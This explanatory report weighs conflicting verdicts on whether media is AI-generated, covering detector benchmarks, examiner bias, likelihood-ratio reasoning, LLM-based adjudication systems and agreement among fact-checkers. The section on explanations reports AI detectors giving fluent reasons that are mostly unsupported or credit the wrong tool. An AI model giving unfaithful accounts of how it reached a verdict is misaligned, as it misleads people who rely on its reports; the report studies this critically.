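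A clean result from a detection tool can be weak evidence that a photograph is authentic. For WildAIGC-Bench, Yu and colleagues matched 20 AI edits with their original photographs. In 17 pairs, most of the 24 systems accepted both versions as real. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a street scene, and somebody had submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the systems correctly told that edit apart from its original.

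### How accurate detectors are on media people actually share

In a study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues estimate that the company's own detectors are around 95 per cent accurate or better when they cover the generator used and nobody has altered the file to fool them. They describe this figure as speculation based on their analyses so far. For off-the-shelf image detectors, they cite research that found precision (the share of flagged files that really are fake) below 70 per cent on difficult test sets. Precision and accuracy measure different things, so the two figures are hard to compare. Deliberate attacks can reduce the share of deepfakes that some detectors catch to below 30 per cent.

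The tests on circulating images suggest that a benchmark score of 95 per cent is a poor guide to everyday use. The ten visual detectors in WildAIGC-Bench averaged 58 per cent balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to fakes and genuine photographs. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. PE-518 had averaged 95 per cent on eight earlier benchmarks but scored 61 per cent on WildAIGC-Bench. General-purpose models averaged 73 per cent, even with captions and other surroundings cropped out, and knowledge of events helped them with some of the pictures.

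At least three-quarters of all 24 systems labelled 222 of the 600 fakes (37 per cent) "real". A single system can also be right when nearly all the others are wrong. All ten visual detectors missed 94 of the fakes, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of those. The sample isn't random, because Yu and colleagues could include a fake only if somebody had documented how it was made or altered. Some of the models may also have been exposed to the images before, which should have made the general-purpose models look better than they are.

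WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* covers about two years of work by its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Of the items the Force examined, 64 per cent were audio, 31 per cent video and 5 per cent images. In 36 per cent of cases, some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result. The experts most often blamed low quality and heavy compression, followed by a lack of diverse training data. In a third of cases they also used other methods, such as checking metadata, analysing the content themselves and tracking related accounts.

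The 36 per cent figure measures how often there was no dependable answer. It doesn't show how often the tools were wrong when they did answer, or how often two experts disagreed. WITNESS doesn't state the number of cases behind it, and journalists presumably send the Force the items they can't resolve themselves. Applying the figure to every clip online would be a mistake, but the figure may be a fair guide to the items that end up in public disputes.

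Better detectors will not remove the problem entirely. Young and colleagues point out that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining errors do more damage, especially when it labels a fake as real.

### How consistent human examiners are

In the study by Rettinger and colleagues, one of the two investigators examined the same 150 images as the classifiers, using only zoom, and got 94 per cent right, compared with 79 per cent for the best classifier. Most of the images came from generators that were several years old, and because only one investigator examined them, we don't know whether a second would have agreed. When the investigator and a classifier gave the same answer, it was correct 97 per cent of the time. They disagreed on between 23 and 36 per cent of the images, depending on the classifier, and the investigator was right in more than four-fifths of those cases.

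Experience in digital forensics may help only up to a point. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) measured how well analysts told real images from AI-generated ones before any training. Those with no background in digital forensics scored 63 per cent, those with less than a year scored 75 per cent, and those with more than a year scored 74 per cent. Each group had only about ten people, so the lack of any gain after the first year could easily be due to chance.

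The voice examiners' results are a stronger warning, because one of them also analysed the Czech recordings with the usual casework software. This examiner had been told to consider synthesis, which routine speaker comparison does not test for separately, but still did not flag two of the four recordings cloned throughout with ElevenLabs. Their likelihood ratios in favour of the same speaker were 14.9 and 32.7, well inside the range for genuine recordings (3.1 to 388). Both are higher than the 13.28 that Truth Labs reported for the Manipur voice, though the methods differed. Malinka and colleagues don't treat two examiners as representative, but only three people in the Czech Republic routinely did this work at the time.

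Sunde and Dror (2021) provide the main evidence that background information sways digital examiners, in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*. They gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same computer file and asked them to investigate a leak of confidential information. According to Bastian, in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, some examiners also received background suggesting strong guilt, weak guilt or innocence, and a control group received only the basic scenario.

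The researchers compared how many of 11 traces each examiner found. Finding the traces required only basic skills, yet nobody found all 11, and only 8 per cent of the examiners found eight or more. Examiners whose background information suggested innocence found fewer traces than those whose information suggested guilt. The examiners also differed in how they interpreted the traces and what they concluded.

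These examiners were searching a computer, not authenticating a photo or recording. A computer holds a lot that an examiner can overlook, and NIST notes in a draft review of digital investigation that two examiners may find different information and both be correct. The effect could be smaller for a 30-second clip. It could also be larger, because judging whether a shadow looks wrong or a breath sounds wrong leaves more room for expectation than finding a deleted file does. Until somebody repeats the experiment with disputed media, it is reasonable to assume that an examiner who has heard "the minister says this is a deepfake" may search for artefacts more persistently than one who hasn't.

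### Who asked for the report

Sunde and Dror varied the story that examiners heard but not who was paying them. No published experiment appears to have given media examiners the same recording and changed only the client, so there is no measurement of how much the client influences a verdict on a photo, video or recording. Who paid for a report also can't, by itself, show that the report is wrong.

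A client can affect the result without biasing anyone's judgement. The client usually decides which copy the laboratory receives, what comparison samples go with it and which question it must answer. In the Manipur case, according to the Trust, the police forwarded only 9 per cent of the recording. A client can also commission several reports and publish only the most helpful one, so the published verdicts would favour the client even if every examiner were impartial.

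Proficiency tests could show how often examiners make mistakes when no client is involved. SWGDE recommends that tests resemble routine casework, and says that examiners need to demonstrate only the processes they regularly use. An examiner can therefore pass a test in image analysis without ever having examined output from a recent generator. There also seems to be no large, recent, published study of how often examiners agree when they authenticate the same images, videos or recordings. The best available evidence on how practising examiners handle voice cloning comes from two people.

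## How can a non-expert weigh verdicts that conflict?

A person who can't read a spectrogram can't settle a dispute between two laboratories by checking their work. Goldman (2001) concludes in *Experts* that such a person can still sometimes have good reasons to trust one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence to use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

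### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Much of the argument in a forensic report is what Goldman calls esoteric: only specialists can tell whether it is true. A novice can still see whether each expert answers the other's points. If one expert answers every point and gets no answers back, Goldman takes that as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. In the dispute over Paul Hansen's photograph, Hansen accounted for the editing history that Krawetz had relied on, and a reader can see without forensic training that this answers the objection. Goldman is warier of quick, fluent replies, because well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

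The number of experts on each side is easy to find out and easy to misuse, as the next part explains.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. An institution certifies people who have mastered the methods it considers fundamental, so a certificate is only as useful as those methods. The Czech voice examiner was an experienced specialist using standard software, but missed half of the fully cloned recordings made with ElevenLabs.

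On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38 per cent of the papers sponsored by non-profits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. No comparable figure exists for media examiners. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to notice. For example, companies that sell deepfake detection all gain if the public believes that deepfakes are everywhere.

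Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only a specialist can judge today, such as a prediction of an eclipse. Something similar happened in the Manipur case when Bhushan acknowledged the cuts. If Truth Labs had the same version, people can count its mistake against it without knowing how to read a waveform.

Few disputed files get such a clear resolution. Tests on files with known answers can help with the rest, but only if those files resemble the disputed one. The detector PE-518, for example, did far better on older benchmarks than on images that had circulated online. Deciding which result applies to a particular picture takes some of the expertise that a novice lacks, and so does applying Goldman's other criteria. These criteria help most when the difference between two experts is large.

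### Why counting heads can mislead

Goldman's main objection to counting experts uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A hundred followers who agree with him add no evidence beyond his own opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is.

He supports this with a short proof. Suppose examiner A reports that a clip is synthetic, and examiner C then reports the same. The likelihood ratio for the two reports together is:

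combined ratio = A's ratio × (chance that C agrees with A if the clip is synthetic ÷ chance that C agrees with A if it is authentic)

If C is as likely to agree with A when A is wrong as when A is right, the part in brackets equals 1 and C's report changes nothing. The same holds if C repeats A's verdict only 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the verdict is true. C's report counts only if C had some chance of catching A's mistake. For example, C might have worked from another copy of the media with another method, or checked A's reasoning for errors and found none.

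The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field often learn from the same sources. His reply also applies to detectors, since developers often train them on the same public image collections.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The cancelling is simple arithmetic, so one can dispute only whether real followers meet the condition for it, and they may not. If C chose A's detector after seeing it do well on similar clips, C's choice is some evidence that the detector is reliable, and so some evidence about the clip. But when ten news sites upload the same video to the same free detector, their ten results still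 count as one test.

One program's verdict can depend almost entirely on another's. *Explaining Without Forgetting* (2026) describes a language model that builds on an existing deepfake detector and explains its verdicts in words. On videos from unfamiliar datasets, versions built on three detectors repeated between 82 and 98 per cent of their detector's errors and agreed with at least 87 per cent of its correct verdicts. Even if the model agreed with every correct verdict and repeated only 82 per cent of the errors, it would be only about 1.2 times as likely to agree when the detector was right as when it was wrong. A user who sees a detector's score and a fluent written analysis might count them as two independent opinions, when the analysis adds little evidence to the score.

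### A worked example

Suppose the known facts about a clip's source suggest a 30 per cent chance that the clip is synthetic. The numbers in this example are invented.

Examiner A finds a pattern in the sound that turns up in 60 per cent of synthetic clips and 3 per cent of authentic ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of synthetic. Examiner B studies the reflections in a window and finds them consistent in a way that occurs in 40 per cent of authentic clips and 5 per cent of synthetic ones. That is a ratio of 8 in favour of authentic. The two findings have nothing to do with each other, so the ratios can be multiplied:

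(30 ÷ 70) × 20 ÷ 8 = 1.07

Odds of 1.07 to 1 are a probability of about 52 per cent. Together the two reports favour synthetic by 2.5 to 1, which is too weak for the mildest phrase on the Forensic Science Regulator's scale. Someone who started at a probability of 5 per cent would end at about 12 per cent.

Now a third report arrives, and it also favours synthetic by 20 to 1. If it is independent, it raises the probability that the file is synthetic to about 96 per cent. But if its writer only ran A's detector again on the same file, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 52 per cent. News reports often leave out whether the analyses were independent.

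In an intermediate case, the third examiner would agree with A 95 per cent of the time when A is right and 80 per cent of the time when A is wrong. The third report then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and the probability rises to 56 per cent.

Finally, another laboratory reports "inconclusive", which normally doesn't change the estimate. But suppose this laboratory's past cases show that it returns "inconclusive" for 20 per cent of authentic clips and 10 per cent of synthetic ones, perhaps because its methods detect most synthetic clips outright. Its verdict then has a ratio of 2 in favour of authentic, and the estimated probability that the clip is synthetic falls from 52 per cent to about 35 per cent.

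### Averaging and multiplying

Many people would average the experts' probabilities instead. Starting from 30 per cent, as the table does, A's verdict alone would give about 90 per cent and B's alone about 5 per cent, for an average of 47 per cent. That is close to the correct 52 per cent only by coincidence.

| Reports | Average of the probabilities | Multiplying the ratios | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
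| 20 to 1 for synthetic, 8 to 1 for authentic, independent | 47% | 52% | 52% |
| Two independent reports, each 20 to 1 for synthetic | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| One finding of 20 to 1, reported twice | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 20 to 1 for synthetic, and an uninformative "inconclusive" | 60% | 90% | 90% |

Averaging fails when the reports contain separate evidence. The average can never be more extreme than the most confident expert's result, and a laboratory that learned nothing can cancel half of what another one found. Multiplying fails when the reports share evidence, because it counts that evidence twice.

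Multiplying is also very sensitive to exaggeration. If A had claimed 2,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, the product would jump from 52 to 99 per cent, while the average would rise only from 47 to 52, so large ratios need checking. An examiner who wrongly calls one authentic file in 50 synthetic can't justify a ratio above 50 to 1, however rare the pattern is.

If examiners report probabilities instead of likelihood ratios, each figure already includes a prior. Two examiners who start with a 30 per cent probability that a file is fake, and learn nothing from examining it, would both report 30 per cent. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of 16 per cent, as if they had found evidence that the file was authentic.

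Averaging makes more sense when two examiners have looked at the same feature and disagree about how much it means, because they are judging a single piece of evidence. When they contradict each other about a plain fact, such as whether a recording contains cuts, neither method helps much, because one examiner has made a mistake and it is better to find out which.

### How AgentFoX adjudicates between detectors

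Several research groups now use language models to weigh conflicting verdicts. The AgentFoX system of Yu and colleagues does this in five steps, using the four image detectors that disagreed on 43.1 per cent of samples.

1. It runs each detector on a reference set of real and generated images and compares the scores with the right answers. From this it calculates a correction for each detector, so that a score of 0.9 means roughly the same whichever detector produced it.
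2. It writes a profile of each detector, covering how the detector works, how accurate it was on the reference set and how well calibrated its scores were. For each new image it adds the corrected scores and notes where they contradict each other.
3. It sorts the reference images into groups by their content, their noise and the traces of a camera's colour filter. It finds the groups closest to the new image and looks up which detectors did best on them. It also records whether each group is large and uniform enough to be a good guide.
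4. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads all this together with GPT-4o's description of anything visually or physically odd in the picture. It decides how far to trust each detector and reaches a verdict.
5. It checks its stated reasons against the recorded evidence, rewrites any that don't match, and produces a report.

The third step automates Goldman's advice on track records by checking how well each detector has done on pictures like this one, rather than on pictures in general.

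Yu and colleagues tested the system on X-Fuse, a set of images chosen because the four detectors disagree about them, and on three collections of images gathered "in the wild".

| Method | Accuracy on high-conflict images | Accuracy on in-the-wild images |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the four detectors | 53% | 68% |
| Average of their probabilities | 57% | 70% |
| Majority vote, including GPT-4o | 62% | 61% |
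| Best trained fusion model | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73% | 76% |
| FakeVLM alone | 76% | 70% |
| AgentFoX | 80% | 78% |

The first column tests voting and averaging under harder conditions than ordinary use. Yu and colleagues gave each pattern of right and wrong answers a fixed quota, which pushes every detector's accuracy towards 50 per cent, and a vote among detectors that are right only about half the time can't achieve much. The second column is more realistic, and there AgentFoX beats GPT-4o alone by only 2 points.

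AgentFoX does worse than GPT-4o alone on the images that most resemble publicly disputed ones. On pictures that had passed through social media, GPT-4o was right 79 per cent of the time and AgentFoX 73 per cent. On recaptured pictures, such as photographs of a screen, the figures were 69 and 65 per cent. The detectors' verdicts on such degraded files seem to make AgentFoX less accurate.

Giving the model conflicting scores without the detector profiles may also reduce its accuracy. With neither the profiles nor the comparison with similar images, accuracy on X-Fuse was 67 per cent, below that of GPT-4o alone. The comparison with similar images accounted for most of the gain.

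When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with FakeVLM, which does slightly better alone, the whole system's accuracy fell to 76 per cent. Their explanation is that FakeVLM gives a verdict, whereas GPT-4o describes what looks odd, and the model can then weigh that description. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it matches the guidance that human examiners should report findings rather than conclusions.

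AgentFoX takes about 27 seconds per image. It doesn't produce a confidence estimate for its decision, so a user can't tell whether the decision was a close call.

### Triage, prompting and arbitration

AgentFoX changes many things at once, which makes it hard to know what helps. In September 2026, Li, Bongini and colleagues built a simpler system and tested its parts separately (*Dissecting Agentic Forensics*). It runs seven detectors that cover five kinds of manipulation. In the triage stage, a separate language model call checks each detector's output and discards it if the detector wasn't designed for that kind of picture or if the signal makes no sense. In the arbitration stage, another call (the judge) weighs the remaining outputs, gives a verdict and names the detector that decided it. They also varied whether the judge's prompt included explicit guidance about conflicts and false alarms.

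One of their examples is an ordinary photograph of zebras, which four of the seven detectors flagged as manipulated. Triage removed two of those flags because they came from detectors of altered faces, and the picture had no human faces. But it kept a flag from RADAR, a detector of local AI edits, which had given the maximum score of 1.00. The model's stated reason was that RADAR's heat map was concentrated on the bodies of two zebras, as it might be if somebody had inserted them. The reasoning was sensible, but the flag was a false alarm. The judge was left with two flags and three clean results.

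The next table gives results on 100 manipulated and 100 authentic images from sources that none of the detectors had been trained or evaluated on. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a "manipulated" verdict, calculated from these results.

| System | Manipulated images caught | Authentic images accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fusion rule, no language model | 100% | 7% | 1.1 |
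| One call for everything (Gemma 4) | 96% | 37% | 1.5 |
| Triage added | 98% | 39% | 1.6 |
| Triage and guidance | 95% | 47% | 1.8 |
| The same, with GPT-4o throughout | 99% | 28% | 1.4 |
| The same as the Gemma 4 system, with GPT-5 as judge | 86% | 82% | 4.8 |

Li and colleagues credit triage with a gain of about 10 points on authentic images. But they compared the complete Gemma system with a single call that, according to their list of variants, lacked both triage and guidance. Adding triage alone raised the score on authentic images from 37 to 39 per cent, a difference of two photographs, and guidance added another eight. Triage did more for the choice of detector, as the judge named one designed for the manipulation in question for 77 of the 100 manipulated images, up from 70.

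The model used as judge mattered far more than either. Replacing Gemma with GPT-5 raised the share of authentic images accepted from 47 to 82 per cent. It also raised the number of manipulated images missed from 5 to 14, so some of the change came from a higher threshold for calling any image fake. The ratio still improved a good deal. Newer models may do better still, since GPT-5 is now well behind the best available.

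Even so, a ratio of 4.8 is modest. For the clip in the worked example, a "manipulated" verdict of that strength would raise the probability of manipulation from 30 per cent to 67 per cent.

### Whether these systems beat simple fusion

They beat the versions of simple fusion that researchers have compared them with, but some of those versions are weak. The rule that Li and colleagues used calls an image manipulated if any of the seven detectors flags it. This rule accepted only 7 per cent of authentic photographs, which is unsurprising because seven independent detectors that each flagged about a third of authentic photographs would together flag 94 per cent of them.

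Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, trained a compact model to choose among five detectors and eight simpler measurements, one at a time, and to stop when it had enough evidence. They also tried a majority vote of the detectors on five benchmarks. The vote did worse than the best single detector on four of them, and the trained model beat both on all five. On a set of 900 images with fakes from recent generators, the vote was right 75 per cent of the time, the best detector 77 per cent and the trained model 82 per cent. Matching the best detector is harder than it sounds, though, because nobody knows in advance which one will be best on a new image.

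Plain averaging can work well when the detectors make different mistakes. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026), two detectors that respond to different cues had AUROCs of 91.3 and 90 per cent separately, and the average of their outputs reached 94 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine file. In *LOGER* (2026), an average of five varied models beat either of its two subgroups. That study averaged log-odds, which is closer to multiplying ratios than to averaging probabilities.

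The main benefit of combining detectors may be that it guards against severe failures. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested single detectors and a combination of them on about 97,000 images covering 31 kinds of fake. On 23 of those kinds, at least one single detector beat the combination. But every single detector failed badly on at least one kind. One scored 21 per cent on a set of face swaps, far worse than guessing, while the combination never did that badly.

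A language model gives less protection when one of its tools is badly wrong. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) covers cyberattack investigations rather than media forensics. In its tests, small open-weight models became much less accurate when the researchers corrupted one of four detectors. Checking the tools' claims against evidence the tools couldn't influence restored most of the lost accuracy. For a disputed video, that evidence could be other footage of the same event.

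None of the three studies of image adjudication compares its system with a statistical method that combines the detectors' results using each detector's record on similar files and allowing for shared errors. AgentFoX comes closest by comparing its system with trained fusion models, but those were trained on a single collection of images and did poorly on others. So it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from the language model's reasoning and how much from better information about the detectors.

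### Whether the explanations give the real reason

These systems produce explanations in confident prose, which a non-expert may find more convincing than a score. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without describing what actually produced the verdict.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *EviDet*. Their detector marks the parts of an image that it treats as evidence of fakery. When they removed the features from those parts, the detector's estimated probability of a fake fell by 0.79 on average. When they kept only the marked parts, it fell by just 0.07. The marked parts therefore drove the verdict. Removing the areas highlighted by Grad-CAM, a common way of producing heat maps, lowered the probability by only 0.18. The comparison favours their own map because they had trained the detector to rely on it, but it does show that a convincing heat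 map can highlight the wrong areas.

The written explanations were much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compared the flaws named in each explanation with flaws that people had marked in the images. Even with their method, 54 per cent of the flaws named were unsupported, compared with 81 per cent for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B and over 99 per cent for FakeVLM. The annotators may have missed some real flaws, but that is unlikely to account for figures this high. FakeVLM had been the strongest model working alone on the high-conflict images, so a model can be fairly good at spotting fakes even when nearly all the reasons it gives are unsupported.

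This is possible because a developer can train the verdict and the explanation almost separately. When *Omni-Fake* (2026) removed the reward for good explanations from its model's training, the explanations got much worse but detection hardly changed. Rewarding explanations that match the tools' output seems to reduce made-up claims. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 7.2 per cent for a model trained this way, against 34.8 per cent for general-purpose models. It uses a different measure from EviDet's, so their figures can't be compared directly.

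Li and colleagues checked only whether the judge credited a detector suited to the manipulation. With GPT-5 as judge, the system correctly identified 86 of the 100 manipulated images and credited a suitable detector for 72 of those 86, so the stated reason was wrong in about one in six of its correct "manipulated" verdicts. The other 72 explanations aren't proven faithful either, because the researchers didn't rerun the judge without the credited detector's report to see whether the verdict changed.

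## How often do fact-checkers disagree, and about what?

Fact-checkers often have to turn conflicting evidence into a public verdict. Researchers who have measured how well those verdicts agree have reached conclusions ranging from almost perfect agreement to only "fair", though their underlying counts are much more similar. When two fact-checkers rate the same item, they give it the same rating roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Researchers mostly disagree about how to interpret the cases where the ratings differ.

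### The main studies

*Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared three American fact-checkers (PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and The Washington Post's Fact Checker) on climate change, the influence of racism and the national debt. According to a summary in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the three agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact assessed racism. Three subjects are too few to establish a general rate of agreement.

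Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) covers statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Lim collected 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Fact Checker, and two raters found 77 claims that both organisations had checked (Lee and colleagues' *Matching claims appendix* describes the method). The organisations agreed on 49 of the 77, as Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) report in *FACTors*. They tended to agree on obvious truths and falsehoods, but agreed less often on statements in between.

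Lee and colleagues used software to match 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact. They found 749 matching claims, 521 of which had identical ratings. Altuncu and colleagues also describe a Brazilian study by Lelo, in which five organisations covering the 2022 elections agreed on 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, gave three professional fact-checkers the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's algorithms had picked out for checking. Each fact-checker researched every article and rated it true, misleading or false, or answered "can't tell". All three gave the same rating to 49.3 per cent of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42 per cent, and all three differed on 8.7 per cent.

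A more recent study, *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault and colleagues, compares fact-checkers with AI assistants on posts from X. In an early version with 100 posts, agreement among the fact-checkers was 64 per cent. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give a later figure of 59.3 per cent, from three hired fact-checkers and 188 posts.

| Study | Material | Same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lim | 77 statements, two organisations | 64% |
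| Lelo | 142 overlapping fact-checks, five organisations | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 matched claims, two organisations | 70% |
| Allen and colleagues | 207 articles, three fact-checkers | 63% for an average pair |
| Renault and colleagues | 188 posts, three fact-checkers | 59% |

The studies used different rating scales, so the small differences between the rows don't mean much.

### What the disagreements are about

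Lee and colleagues read through the 228 matched claims with different ratings and sorted them by cause.

- In 98 cases, Snopes had used a finer set of ratings, which includes labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam" that PolitiFact lacks.
- In 59, the two had emphasised different things. Both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21 per cent pay rise. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact chose Mostly False because their office budgets had gone up.
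- In 57, the claims weren't really the same. One said that five people died in the Capitol riot, the other that only one did.
- In 13, Snopes had said Unproven and PolitiFact False. Snopes checked a rumour about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine on 9 April 2021, and PolitiFact checked it three days later, when more was known.
- One case was a contradiction. Ben Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. The two organisations disagreed about whether "anyone" meant only illegal immigrants.

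From this they conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact contradicted each other once in 749 claims, which probably understates how often the two disagree. The Carson case is a dispute about what a sentence meant, so it looks little different from the 59 differences in emphasis. They also examined only the claims with different ratings. When they tested their software on Lim's hand-labelled data, a quarter of the pairs it matched were not the same claim. At that rate, about 190 of the 749 pairs would be mismatched, and the manual check found only 57 of them. The rest would be counted as agreements, since two organisations that rate most claims false will often give different claims the same rating.

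Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, reach a similar conclusion about statements by Donald Trump. They looked for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse in The Washington Post's database of Trump's false and misleading claims, and 22.6 per cent were missing. Where both fact-checkers had graded a statement, their grades correlated at only 0.45 (1 would be a perfect match), but the researchers describe nearly complete agreement about whether statements were false.

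Some of that agreement comes from the study's design, because the database contains only statements that the Post had already judged false or misleading. If the Post had looked at one of PolitiFact's "half true" statements and found little wrong with it, the study would have counted it as one the Post hadn't checked. The pattern of missing statements is consistent with this: 35 per cent of the "half true" statements were missing from the database, compared with about 20 per cent of those with worse ratings. More convincing evidence of agreement comes from the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, only one of which appeared in the Post's database.

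### How a scale can create disagreement

A preliminary version of Lim's study reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", and some news sites took this to mean that fact-checkers are bad at their jobs. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute, checked the tables and found no statement that one organisation had called true and the other false. Lim had split each rating scale in half, so PolitiFact's "Half True" and the Post's "Three Pinocchios" counted as opposites, although an editor might see little difference between them. At least seven of the 14 were neighbouring ratings like these.

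The media scholar Michelle Amazeen simplified the scales differently in a study of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, and found much higher consistency. Amazeen treated every degree of inaccuracy the same, so "Mostly True" and "Pants on Fire" would both count as finding something wrong. Both ways of simplifying are honest, but each strongly affects how much consistency a study finds.

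Intermediate categories cause disagreement even when people are only recording a verdict someone else has given. Wack and Warren asked two people to read 100 answers from Grok, X's AI assistant, and record whether each one called a post true or false, gave a mixed verdict or declined to judge. The two readers agreed on 84 per cent of the answers, and on 99 per cent of the 72 that both had recorded as either true or false.

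### Agreement by chance

Two fact-checkers who rate almost everything false will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the claims. Kappa (κ) is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The chance figure depends on how often each person uses each rating. In this invented example, two fact-checkers rate 100 claims:

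| | B says true | B says false |
|---|---|---|
| A says true | 2 | 5 |
| A says false | 5 | 88 |

The two fact-checkers agree on 90 claims out of 100. But each calls 93 per cent of the claims false, so by chance they would agree on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or 87 per cent. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Of the 12 claims that at least one of them calls true, they agree on only two. If they agreed on 45 true claims and 45 false ones instead, the same 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

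*Decide less, communicate more* (2025) sets out a common convention in which a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are arbitrary, and kappa can be low even when raters make only a few mistakes, if true claims are rare. It therefore helps to have the raw agreement rate as well as kappa.

Few published fact-checks rate a claim favourably. Lee and colleagues found that 11 per cent of PolitiFact's ratings and 29 per cent of Snopes' were True or Mostly True. If the two gave favourable ratings at random at those rates, they would still agree 66 per cent of the time on whether a claim deserved one. The 70 per cent agreement in that study is not corrected for chance.

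Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.38 for Allen's three fact-checkers. Since an average pair agreed on 63 per cent of the articles, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 41 per cent of them. People misread kappa as a percentage of agreement. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, calls a kappa of 0.42 from another study "less than one-half", as if the fact-checkers had agreed less than half the time, but two people with that kappa can agree on well over half of what they rate.

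Better instructions can raise agreement. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts sorted the sources cited in AI-written news answers into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. Their agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, after the researchers refined the guidelines. But sorting sources is probably easier than judging whether a claim is true.

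Revising the task doesn't always improve agreement, even when everyone has the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more*, five medical experts assessed the same five claims using the same research abstracts. The researchers revised the task several times after feedback from the experts, but agreement stayed low. Five claims are too few for a general estimate, but the disagreement can't be explained by the experts having found different studies.

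### Which claims get checked twice

Studies of published fact-checks can only compare claims that at least two organisations chose to check. The FACTors collection covers 39 organisations and 113,762 different claims, of which only 2,977 (2.6 per cent) were checked by more than one organisation. These are probably the more famous claims, and perhaps the more obviously false ones, because an organisation that finds a claim too unclear can drop it without publishing anything.

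Allen's fact-checkers had to rate every article they were given, and the articles had been selected because they looked doubtful. They agreed less about political articles than about others. The average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest.

Published fact-checks also aren't independent. In the DMX case, PolitiFact cited Snopes's earlier article. Careful journalists ought to read each other's work, but when they do, two matching verdicts may be weaker evidence than two separate investigations.

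"One contradiction in 749" and "fair agreement" can both be accurate, because the first counts only flat contradictions on claims that two organisations chose to publish, while the second reflects every difference in rating on articles that somebody else chose.

### Community Notes and language models

X's Community Notes programme lets users write notes on posts, and publishes a note when raters with differing political views find it helpful. Its rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. Wack and Warren collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify and found that 3.3 per cent had a displayed note. Contributors had also written 2,981 notes vouching for questioned posts, which X could not display. Comparing fact-checkers with displayed notes therefore cannot show how often the two would agree that a post is accurate. The two may also agree partly because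 crowd-sourced checks sometimes rely on professional ones, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025).

On the 188 posts in Renault's study, the language model Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. This shows why a single fact-checker's rating is a poor standard for grading a model, though it doesn't show that Grok was right. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict PolitiFact's ratings on its six-point scale. A model could be marked wrong on some of those items for giving the rating that the Post would give.

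### Whether ambiguous claims can be checked at all

In 2013 the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checking should be abandoned. Many political statements are ambiguous or combine several claims, and giving them a single rating treats them as settled. Whether the national debt is a grave danger, for instance, depends on forecasts and on what someone is willing to give up to reduce it. Uscinski and Butler said that the way fact-checkers choose statements, consider evidence and reach judgments falls short of scientific standards and threatens to stifle political debate.

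Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics' sample was faulty. They had drawn examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, which introduced the kind of selection effect they were criticising. Amazeen could also point to fact-checkers' consistent verdicts on campaign advertisements.

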